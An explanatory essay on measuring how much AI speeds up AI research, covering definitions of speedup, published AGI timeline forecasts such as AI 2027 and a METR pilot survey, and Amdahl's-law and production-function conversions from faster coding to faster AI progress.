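# Measured speedup of AI research as a test between short and long AGI timelines

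## The question, and what "speedup" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at the level of human experts. A forecaster's *timeline* is a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. People usually quote its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. Some well-informed people have *short* timelines, with a median within a few years, and others have *long* ones, with a median a decade or more away.

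Some of the spread comes from definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), counts a system as AGI once it can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) sets a higher bar, requiring AI that can cost-effectively replace humans at more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. But people would still disagree if they shared a definition. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions.

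Part of the reason is that both camps expect much the same things in the near term. Newman described a slow scenario and a fast one, and in both, AI models keep improving on benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare models. A record score next spring would therefore be consistent with either scenario. In the slow scenario, the gains stay within neatly packaged problems with checkable answers, while in the fast one they spread to messier work.

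Forecaster Eli Lifland's case for short timelines starts from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering tasks, and extrapolates to the date when models will score about as high as the benchmark allows. It then lists what would still separate such a model from one that speeds up AI research several times over: longer tasks, tasks with poor feedback, large codebases, and cost. Finally, it estimates how long developers will need to close those gaps. There is little data on that last step, and in an online discussion around the start of 2025, Lifland conceded that people with strong intuitions for long timelines could expect the gaps to stay open for a long time without his data coming close to refuting them. Critics of the method go further, arguing that developers train towards whatever they can measure, so benchmark scores should rise faster than abilities nobody knows how to measure,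 which makes fast-rising scores a poor guide to how soon those abilities will come.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first view divided by its probability under the second, and multiplying a person's prior odds by it gives their new odds. Suppose a baker's dough has not risen after an hour, and the baker thinks a cold kitchen and dead yeast are equally likely causes. Flat dough was 95% likely under either explanation, so the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1 and the baker has learned nothing about which is true. The baker then moves the bowl somewhere warm and the dough rises. That had an 80% chance of happening if the kitchen was too cold and perhaps a 4% chance if the yeast was dead, since warmth alone can puff dough up a little. The ratio is 20, so odds of 1:1 become 20:1, or about 95% for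 the cold kitchen. A second baker who started at nine to one in favour of dead yeast would end at 20:9, or about 69% for the cold kitchen. Two people can therefore accept the same measurement and still disagree.

Next year's benchmark scores will be mostly uninformative about whether AGI timelines are short or long. A proposed alternative is to measure how much AI already speeds up AI research. Newman thought this was probably the most important question about which path the world is on, and Sarma and colleagues call it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

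### Why AI research is a special case

When AI helps a lawyer draft contracts faster, the speedup reflects how good AI has become but doesn't help build the next model. A speedup in AI research does help build it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, simulates this feedback loop. Better AI supplies more cognitive labour for AI research, which produces better software and therefore better AI. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI improves AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating.

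In a model built around this loop, faster AI research helps to bring the arrival date forward, so the modellers have to estimate the speedup. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. A significant part of the change came from assuming smaller speedups before full automation. A simpler model that the group published in 2026 takes today's coding speedup as one of three inputs and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Two people who agree on everything else but put today's speedup at 2 and 1.1 (excesses of 1 and 0.1) will therefore get different arrival dates, because the first starts more than three doublings ahead.

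So someone whose short timeline depends on the loop should expect a speedup to appear early and grow. Someone who thinks AGI requires fundamentally new ideas that present-day AI cannot help find can accept that routine research has become much faster without changing their timeline. The absence of a speedup may therefore be stronger evidence against short timelines than a large speedup is against long ones.

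Several forecasters have said that good evidence about speedup would change their timelines. Ryan Greenblatt calls the current level of speedup a "tractable empirical crux" in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about a model from the AI developer Anthropic. Greenblatt would shorten his own timeline substantially if the speedup proved much higher than he thinks, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it proved much lower than they think. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, similarly suggests that even rough estimates of speedup could constrain a timeline model more tightly than the usual input, the length of task that an AI can complete. Not everyone who read METR's note agreed. Newman had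 already raised a more practical worry, that nobody outside the leading companies may be able to see the speedup.

People use "speedup", "uplift" and "productivity gain" for at least five different quantities, which can differ by a factor of nearly ten in the same workplace in the same week.

### Five quantities under one name

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Task speedup | How much faster a person finishes a given task with AI than without it |
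| Value uplift | How much more valuable a worker's total output is with AI, after changes in which tasks the worker chooses |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which researchers would have to work faster at everything to match the help AI gives them |
| Software progress multiplier | How many times faster algorithms and training methods improve than they would without AI help, with computing power held fixed |
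| Capability acceleration | How many times faster the models' measured abilities improve than in an earlier period, whatever the cause |

Ruth is a hypothetical researcher at an AI company, and all her numbers are invented. Before AI, she spent 10 hours of her 40-hour week on routine code (scripts, plots, data cleaning) and 30 hours on everything else (choosing experiments, debugging large training runs, reading results, sitting in meetings). She now has a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code largely by itself. The agent lets her finish the routine code ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest of her work.

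On a routine script, then, Ruth's task speedup is 10. Her speedup for the whole week depends on whether we count the tasks she used to do or the ones she does now, as METR (2026) explains in a note on how people switch between tasks. Her old work would now take 31 hours instead of 40, an uplift on *old tasks* of about 1.3. But hardly anyone with such a tool does only their old tasks. Ruth still spends 10 hours a week on routine code, and in that time she now does what would once have taken 100 hours, including dashboards, extra plots and a tool for browsing logs. Her new week would take 130 hours by hand, so her uplift on *new tasks* is 130/40, or 3.25.

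Her value uplift is between those two figures. METR derives this ordering from the economics of price indices, assuming that people know how much AI helps them with each task and divide their time accordingly. The old-task figure is too low because it leaves out what Ruth gains by shifting her effort towards work that now takes less time. The new-task figure is too high because it counts all the hours she would have needed to build dashboards by hand, which she would never have done. METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". A week full of such tasks can save an enormous amount of time compared with doing them by hand, yet add almost no value. Suppose Ruth's manager judges her month's work to be worth 1.5 times as much as a month without AI, so that her value uplift is 1.5. Ruth herself might well have given a higher figure. When METR (2026)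 designed a survey of technical workers, its staff suspected that people asked about productivity commonly think of speed, and that speed would overstate value.

Ruth's week can also mislead an observer through a *selection effect*, a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks measured are not typical of those one wants to know about. She gives the agent the jobs it is good at, so a log of its sessions would show a tenfold speedup and omit the 30 hours in which it was no use to her. Selection can also make the speedup look too small. METR (2026) had this problem in a trial that required programmers to do half of their tasks without AI. Some enthusiasts did not want to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI to help with.

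Researcher uplift covers the research staff as a whole. It is how many times faster everyone would have to work, at everything including meetings and thinking, for the company to be indifferent between that speedup and keeping its AI. Greenblatt calls it "serial labor acceleration", while Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calls it serial researcher uplift. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pictures each researcher inside a bubble where, at an uplift of 10, ten days pass for every day outside. The word "serial" distinguishes this speedup from an increase in headcount. A *parallel* uplift of 10 would mean that AI is as useful as having ten times as many researchers, which is much less useful than a serial uplift of 10 because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

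For a single worker, value uplift and researcher uplift can be equal, and Kwa calculates researcher uplift as the ratio of output with AI to output without it. At Ruth's company the two differ because some of her colleagues mostly plan and supervise large training runs, where the agent helps less. We assume the researcher uplift there is 1.4.

Faster researchers do not make research faster by the same factor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from a group that tracks trends in the field, defines software progress as a fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Finding such savings takes *experiment compute*, the computing power used to test research ideas rather than to train the final model. Ruth can now have an experiment ready by Tuesday instead of Thursday, but the queue for chips is no shorter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*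 (2026) notes that research output tends to rise by less than the uplift on human tasks, because labour is only one part of research. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, as Cotra assumes for simplicity, a researcher uplift of 1.4 gives a software progress multiplier of about 1.2. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, calls this multiplier the "AI R&D progress multiplier".

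Software is only one of the things that make models better. Another is the computing power used to train them. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines the two as "effective compute". A model trained with twice the computing power, on algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, has four times the effective compute. Suppose that software accounts for two thirds of progress, which is Greenblatt's rough guess, and that the company's training compute keeps growing at its old rate. The capability acceleration is then about 1.1, meaning that the company's models improve about 1.1 times as fast as before, even though Ruth truthfully reports a tenfold speedup.

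Analysts measure capability acceleration with a *capabilities index*, a single score that combines many benchmarks and covers several generations of models. Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Comparing how fast the index rises in two periods gives the acceleration but not its cause. If Ruth's company had also doubled the growth rate of its training compute, its models would be improving nearly 1.5 times as fast as before, but AI's help would have added only about 0.1 to that multiple. If AI's help alone had caused an acceleration of 1.5, then under the same assumptions the software progress multiplier would have to be 1.75 and the researcher uplift about 3, more than twice what Ruth's company has.

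## What short- and long-timeline forecasters predicted for AI research speed

The most detailed predictions of AI research speed come from forecasters with short timelines. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional leading AI company from mid-2025 until December 2027, when it builds superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task). The story gives the company's software progress multiplier at several points. It is 1.5 in early 2026 and, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), 1.9 by the end of that year. In January 2027 the company's older model can double the pace of algorithmic progress, and its newest one can triple it.

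Two supplements explain where these figures came from. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 were making algorithms improve 1.03 to 1.3 times as fast as they would have without AI. He and Lifland then estimated that algorithms would be improving 1.05 to 1.6 times as fast as in 2024 once AI saturated RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering tasks, by scoring about as well as the best humans at no more than a human's cost. Because AI was already helping a little in 2024, the total speedup relative to no AI is the product of the two estimates, or about 1.5 using the middle of each range. The trend in scores pointed to saturation some time in 2026, so the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026 is roughly what the supplement implies, or perhaps a few months early.

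The multipliers then grow quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, gives a multiplier of 5 to a *superhuman coder*. This is an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer 30 times faster and is efficient enough that the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher. The forecast gives 25 to an AI that matches the best human AI researcher at similar speed and scale, 250 to one vastly better than any human researcher, and 2,000 to superintelligence. In the AI 2027 scenario, the four systems arrive in March, August, November and December 2027.

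The story could not end in 2027 without such large multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need for each step with no help from AI and no increase in training compute. Their central estimates were about 4 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, 19 more to the vastly superhuman researcher, and 95 more to superintelligence. The fictional company does these 118 years of human research in nine months. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same work would take more than twenty years.

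*AI 2027* was a fast scenario even by its writers' own estimates. Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes Lifland as giving a 20% chance to events moving at least that quickly. In April 2025, Jurkovic's median for a superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and the median of three forecasters from the company FutureSearch was 2033. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarized 2025 and 2026 as a period of gradually improving agents. Nobody in the group predicted a dramatic speedup before 2027.

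A programming error also caused part of the early speedup in the underlying model. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the multiplier's excess over 1 to grow exponentially between the present and the superhuman coder. A multiplier that starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5 should then be 1.87 at the halfway point, but their code applied the exponential growth to the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06. In December 2025 they reported that the mistake had moved the model's median date by about nine months. The error would also have partly affected any comparison between the original model and a speedup measured in 2026.

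### Later and lower estimates

The error explains only part of the delay that appeared when the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model at the end of 2025. About two of the added years came from reducing the effect of AI's help before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model ignored diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI doubled research output and kept it doubled, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, even though improvements tend to get harder to find. The forecasters said that fixing the model had changed their views more than any new evidence had.

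Their forecasts soon reversed direction and moved earlier. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather give up its human programmers than the AI. The dates moved because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected.

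By mid-2026 the group was extrapolating research speed directly. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's central guesses for the three-number model mentioned earlier: AI already makes coding at the leading companies 2 times as fast, the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. These guesses imply a coding speedup of 3 after five months, 5 after ten and 20 after about 21. This forecast can be tested sooner than most statements about AGI. If coding were still only twice as fast in mid-2027, Kokotajlo would have to give up either the doubling time or his estimate of the 2026 speedup.

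Ryan Greenblatt expected a smaller speedup. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he guessed that AI would speed up research engineering at the leading companies by around 2x in early 2027. In *My picture of the present in AI*, from April 2026, he estimated that AI was speeding up engineering by 1.6x and AI progress as a whole by about 1.15x. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. That range probably also refers to overall AI progress, because Mowshowitz sets it beside estimates of how fast models are improving.

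Greenblatt does not have a long timeline, however. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He could hold both views because he expected most of the acceleration to come late, when AI is close to automating all of the work.

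The table lists these forecasts alongside the slow scenario Newman published in January 2025, in which AI speeds up researchers' work by "only a factor of two".

| Forecaster | Made | What the number measures | When it applies | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman, slow scenario | January 2025 | Speedup of researchers' work | Up to 2035 | 2 |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | April 2025 | Software progress multiplier | 2022–2024 AI tools | 1.03–1.3 |
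| Lifland and Jurkovic | April 2025 | Software progress relative to 2024 | RE-Bench saturated | 1.05–1.6 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Software progress multiplier | Early 2026 | 1.5 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Software progress multiplier | End of 2026 | 1.9 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Software progress multiplier | January 2027 | 2, then 3 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Software progress multiplier | Superhuman coder (March 2027) | 5 |
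| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Software progress multiplier | Later milestones (August to December 2027) | 25, 250, 2,000 |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Speedup of research engineering | Early 2027 | About 2 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Speedup of engineering | April 2026 | 1.6 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Speedup of overall AI progress | April 2026 | About 1.15 |
| Greenblatt, reported by Mowshowitz | By November 2026 | Speedup, probably of overall AI progress | 2026 | 1.15–1.3 |
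| Kokotajlo | Mid-2026 | Speedup of coding | Mid-2026 | 2 |
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2026 | Speedup of coding | Automated coder | 20 |

The rows measure different things, but some can be roughly converted to a common measure. In *AI 2027*, better algorithms make up about half of AI progress. If the other half continues at its old pace, multipliers of 1.5, 1.9 and 5 on algorithmic progress make overall AI progress 1.25, 1.45 and 3 times as fast. For the end of 2026, *AI 2027*, one of the fastest published scenarios, therefore implies about 1.45, while Greenblatt expected 1.3 at most, and only a very precise measurement could distinguish the two.

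Newman's slow scenario is also close to *AI 2027* at first. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in Cotra's simplification, doubling researchers' speed multiplies the pace of software progress by about 1.4. The fictional company in *AI 2027* has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, but it passes 3 within a year or so, while Newman's researchers are still working only twice as fast in 2035. A single measurement in 2026 could therefore fit both scenarios, and a second one a year later would be much more informative.

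### Four kinds of long-timeline view

Forecasters might expect AGI, or its effects, to be far off for at least four reasons, and these have different implications for AI research speed.

The simplest reason to expect long timelines is that AI doesn't help researchers much. FutureSearch (2025) contrasted its own forecast with the case for much longer timelines that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, made in October 2025. Asked what was holding coding agents back, Karpathy replied, "Actually making it work." He gave no number, but if agents seldom work well enough to trust, researcher uplift should stay close to 1, near the bottom of Jurkovic's range for 2024, even while benchmark scores climb. A large measured speedup would count against this view more than against any other long-timeline view.

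Others accept that AI makes researchers much faster at many tasks but think that something else will limit progress. Newman's essay on *AI 2027* relies on *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing about the effect of speeding up part of a process. Even if AI did half of a job instantly, the whole job would be only twice as fast if the other half took as long as before. Newman lists AI developers' many tasks besides running experiments, including cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. Some of these will be harder to automate than others, and a multiplier of 2,000 would require AI to speed up nearly everything. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch AI, are prominent among those who emphasise a different limit, the supply of computing power for experiments.

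On this view, AI should produce large task speedups, and perhaps a large coding speedup, while the software progress multiplier levels off. The table's only number for this view is Newman's figure of 2 for researchers' work. Newman wrote that AI already gave "deep" speedups, meaning very large ones on a few tasks such as coding simple video games. The *AI 2027* forecast also requires "broad" speedups, across many tasks. To test whether that forecast was right, Newman proposed tracking what share of all research tasks AI speeds up by a factor of 1.1, 1.5 or 2. A steady rise in that share would suggest that the bottlenecks are easing, while growing speedups on the same few tasks would suggest that they still limit progress.

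In reply to Newman, a commenter imagined copying the thousand best mathematicians a billion times each and running the copies a thousand times faster. The commenter argued that mathematics would surely advance more than a thousand times as fast, because pure mathematics needs hardly any computing power. Mathematicians also do many kinds of work, so if variety alone limited the speedup, it should limit mathematics too. Newman conceded that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He had not realised that the "superhuman AI researcher" was meant to be competitive with people at nearly every activity in AI research. The shortage of computing power is therefore the stronger objection, and short-timeline forecasters already allow for some of it. Lifland and Jurkovic supposed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might make algorithms improve only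 15% faster.

A third group thinks AI could automate much of AI research without reaching AGI, because AGI needs abilities or data that this research does not readily supply. Newman thought that law, business planning and other fields might each need their own way of generating training data and judging answers, probably with help from experts. Kokotajlo himself finds it plausible that current models do not keep learning on the job as people do, and that they need far more data than people to learn the same thing.

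The *AI 2027* forecast contains a mild example of disagreement about missing abilities. FutureSearch, Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, separate an AI that saturates RE-Bench from a superhuman coder. FutureSearch's central estimates add up to about 75 months, compared with 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. One of the biggest differences is over working from a vague description with no automatic tests. FutureSearch allowed 18 months for that step, Lifland 6 and Jurkovic 3. Measuring today's research speed precisely would do little to settle which of them is right.

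AI research can speed up a lot while AIs still lack some abilities, at least for a while. Kokotajlo answers that researchers who work much faster will find the missing methods sooner. This is persuasive if the obstacle is an undiscovered algorithm, but less so if it is experience that AIs can gather only as fast as real-world events happen. For example, an AI that needs the results of 500 sales pitches has to wait for the customers to decide, however fast its developers write code.

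Some people expect AGI soon but think it will change the world slowly. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who do not worry about catastrophic risks from AI hold both beliefs. She proposes asking how many years of progress at the old human pace, in fields such as batteries, robotics and materials, would fit into one calendar year after AI automates scientists' intellectual work. Some people expect centuries' worth within a year or so. Others think AGI would help rich economies keep growing at 2% a year for a little longer, or add half a percentage point to that rate. Cotra gives no figure for AI research speed under either position. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will spread slowly.

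Someone who takes this position could accept every multiplier in the table up to at least 5 without revising their view of the pace of social change. Whether their timeline is long depends on the definition of AGI. It is short if the definition covers only what AI can do. Under Newman's economic definition, slow adoption could delay AGI if the cost of adapting workplaces counts.

### METR's pilot forecasting study

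In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study of how far evidence could reduce the disagreement. The study had two small panels. One had 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. The other had 10 superforecasters, who are not AI specialists but have excellent records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. METR defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If algorithms make up half of progress and the rest does not accelerate, the software progress multiplier has to average about 5 over the two years. In *AI 2027*, reaching 5 takes a superhuman coder. Someone could therefore answer "almost certainly not" and still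 have a fairly short timeline, such as expecting superhuman coders in 2029.

The median expert gave threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR then asked both panels to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Neither panel thought it would learn much from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many of the forecasters already expected that to happen by 2027.

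The superforecasters moved much more than the experts. Their odds of threefold acceleration went from 8:92 to 18:82, as if success at month-long projects were about 2.5 times as likely in a world heading for that acceleration as in one that was not. The same likelihood ratio for the experts was about 1.03. Both ratios are rough, because a group's median need not behave like one person's beliefs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18%, but this describes only the superforecasters, since the experts started higher and stayed there.

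METR concluded that evidence of success on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Forecasters would still disagree about what acceleration would lead to. The researchers also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and a rise in disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The median superforecaster gave each event a probability below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. A gap remained when forecasters were asked to suppose that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The experts generally took threefold acceleration to imply AGI. The superforecasters were split on that and doubted that AGI would cause such events, which puts many of them close to the slow-change view.

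Eighteen people are too few to represent either profession, and METR calls the results only suggestive. On some questions, individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But the study does show that people can agree about how fast research will go and still expect very different futures.

### Is research speed the earliest sign?

Research speed is an attractive test partly because it should change before AGI arrives. Other things should also change before then, and some are much easier to observe.

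In January 2025, Newman listed signs that the public could check to judge whether AGI was only a few years away. Progress in mathematics and coding would have to spread to tasks without clear right answers. Agents would have to work reliably for hours in open settings such as the internet, and people beyond the early enthusiasts would have to find them worth paying for. Spending on data centres would keep growing exponentially, and about once a year researchers would find a new technique as important as training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If AGI was that close, he expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

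The agent indicator began to separate his two scenarios quite soon. In the slow one, agents are still mostly disappointing well past 2030. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in February 2026, it found that people were using coding agents more and more autonomously, and that the agents were possibly a little more reliable than *AI 2027* had suggested. This evidence was visible without access to company records, and it counts against the slow scenario, at least for coding.

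Benchmark scores are available even sooner but are harder to interpret. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the best model reached 74.5%. METR measures how long a coding task AI can complete with 80% reliability. On that measure, progress was slightly faster than a central trajectory from the original model (1.04 times its pace) but much slower than the trajectory the forecasters had mistakenly drawn on their published graph (0.66 times its pace).

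Revenue is a useful measure because companies count it carefully. OpenAI's had reached an annual rate of about $20 billion by the time of the grading, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* presents a separate survey as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. The survey gave conflicting signals, because respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two but overestimated the SWE-bench score for the end of 2025, predicting 88% when the actual score was 81%.

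Kokotajlo said in advance that he would take revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for a shorter timeline, and a mere doubling as evidence for a longer one. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company gives to customers instead of its own researchers, and nobody knows what level of revenue corresponds to an automated coder. One would expect revenue to grow fast whether AI were about to automate research or were simply a very useful product.

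Economy-wide effects will probably come last. In *AI 2027*, the stock market has risen 30% in a year by late 2026 and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, but the bigger changes come later. In Cotra's picture of a fast takeoff, too, physical technology hardly improves while AI rapidly improves itself. Bengio and colleagues add that medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years to reach widespread use. Little change in economy-wide productivity by the end of 2026 would therefore be consistent with both short and long timelines.

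Many short timelines depend on a feedback loop, and research speed is closer to that loop than any of these measures. In the mid-2026 update, the forecasters gave coding speedup more weight than their other two methods, revenue and task length, because they were more confident about what level it would reach with an automated coder. Six months earlier, Kokotajlo had written that he would rather extrapolate coding speedup than task length if there were good measurements of it for every half-year.

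In the February grading, research speed scored worse than the other measures, with a grade of 17%. One of the graders commented on Second Thoughts that most of the shortfall came from revising the estimated starting level. After METR's first trial found that AI tools were slowing programmers down, the group lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning, so the uncertainty about the level was as large as a year's growth.

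In practice, agents and revenue gave outsiders evidence sooner than research speed did, and the predictions for research speed diverge sharply only in 2027. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project guessed that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. By the middle of 2026, Kokotajlo had extrapolated coding speed, revenue and task length separately and found that all three gave almost the same date for an automated coder, so he had learned little from coding speed that he could not have learned from revenue. He took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence, though the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced the numbers it chose.

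## How faster coding converts into faster AI progress

Kokotajlo's mid-2026 forecast is about coding speed, *AI 2027* gives multipliers for algorithmic progress, and some of the newest measurements track how fast finished models improve. Comparing them requires converting a speedup at one stage of AI development into a speedup at the next. Some of the speedup is lost in each conversion, and forecasters disagree about how much.

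### Amdahl's law

If AI makes a share *p* of some work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes this many times as fast:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Ruth, the hypothetical researcher with the coding agent, used to spend a quarter of her week writing routine code and now writes it ten times faster. With *p* = 0.25 and *s* = 10, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1.29. An infinitely fast agent would raise that only to 1.33.

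By the same formula, the multiplier of 2,000 that Newman questioned in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* is possible only if at most one part in 2,000 of the original work continues at human speed. Newman wrote that, in practice, the law often starts to matter when people try to make a system just twice as fast.

The *AI 2027* forecasters had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but carries them out worse than people do. Even if carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time and got no faster, much better choices could still more than double the rate of progress. Amdahl's law limits only how much time is saved, and an hour spent on the right experiment may be worth several spent on the wrong one. Newman did not think better choices would get around every bottleneck, and expected AI to acquire good judgement about experiments only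 late.

In the discussion that followed, Newman gave an example with 200 research activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes far better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives no real help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. Greenblatt replied that the AI researchers in the forecast work 30 times as fast as people, so if they were merely as good as people at the last 10 activities, the limit would rise to 3,000. Newman answered that speed doesn't help where AI is incompetent, since a huge staff of fast agents that choose experiments badly may be worth very little.

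Both can be right, because they were describing different stages. Once AI can replace every human researcher, no work is left at human speed, so Amdahl's law cannot limit the speedup. It can still limit the speedup before that point, and every measurement so far comes from that period.

But the law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Ruth's manager judged her output to be worth 1.5 times as much as before, above her supposed ceiling of 1.33. She now does more of the tasks that have become quick, and some of them replace tasks that are still slow. For example, a few extra plots may settle a question that would otherwise have taken an afternoon of argument. Economists account for this substitution with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields.

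### From more code to more research

Suppose research has two inputs, code and everything else. The simplest common formula, *Cobb-Douglas*, is:

research output = code^*c* × other work^(1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. Extra code alone always increases output, but less than proportionally. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, while doubling only the code multiplies it by 2^*c*, which is about 1.4 if *c* is one half.

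A more general formula, *CES* (constant elasticity of substitution), adds a parameter, σ, that measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, it reduces to Cobb-Douglas. Inputs are called *complements* when σ is below 1 and *substitutes* when it is above 1.

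Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per person to the company's codebase as in 2021–2024. In July 2026, Kwa used these formulas to estimate the researcher uplift this implied. He assumed that researchers had spent half of their time coding, roughly the median answer among people he asked, and that AI did not speed up the other half. Under Cobb-Douglas, researcher uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

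One might expect this answer to depend heavily on σ. If thinking and planning are the real bottleneck, an eightfold increase in code should hardly matter. Yet Kwa found that the answer barely moves:

| σ | Coding speedup needed to produce 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
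| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The amount of code researchers produce depends on how they spend their time as well as on how fast their tools are. At a σ of 0.5, extra code is worth little without more of everything else, so sensible researchers would cut their coding to 17% of the week. To produce eight times the code in a third of the hours, they would need tools that made them 23 times as fast, and they would also have far more time for other work. At a σ of 2, they would spend most of the week coding, and a speedup of 4.8 would be enough to produce eight times the code. The resulting uplift is nearly the same because the code is more valuable in the second case, which offsets the smaller speedup.

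This is partly luck, because the effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to 8. At 20 times the old output, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.4 if σ is 0.5 and 6.0 if σ is 2, so the method will become less reliable as code output grows.

The uplift is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumed one half for simplicity, but acknowledged substantial uncertainty. The uplift is exactly 2 if the share was a third, 1.7 if it was a quarter (as it was for Ruth), and 4.3 if it was 70%.

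An eightfold rise in code is also evidence about σ. Suppose other work were a strict bottleneck and had taken up half of researchers' week. Even by spending no time on coding, they could at most have doubled that work, so they would have had no use for more than twice the code. Either the bottleneck is not strict, or they are writing a lot of code they don't need. Kwa favours the first explanation, but the second is the main reason his estimate could be wrong.

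His first adjustment accounts for AI helping most with low-stakes code. For example, a throwaway plotting script might now take a twentieth of the time it used to, while the code that controls a large training run might still take a third. With assumptions like these, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

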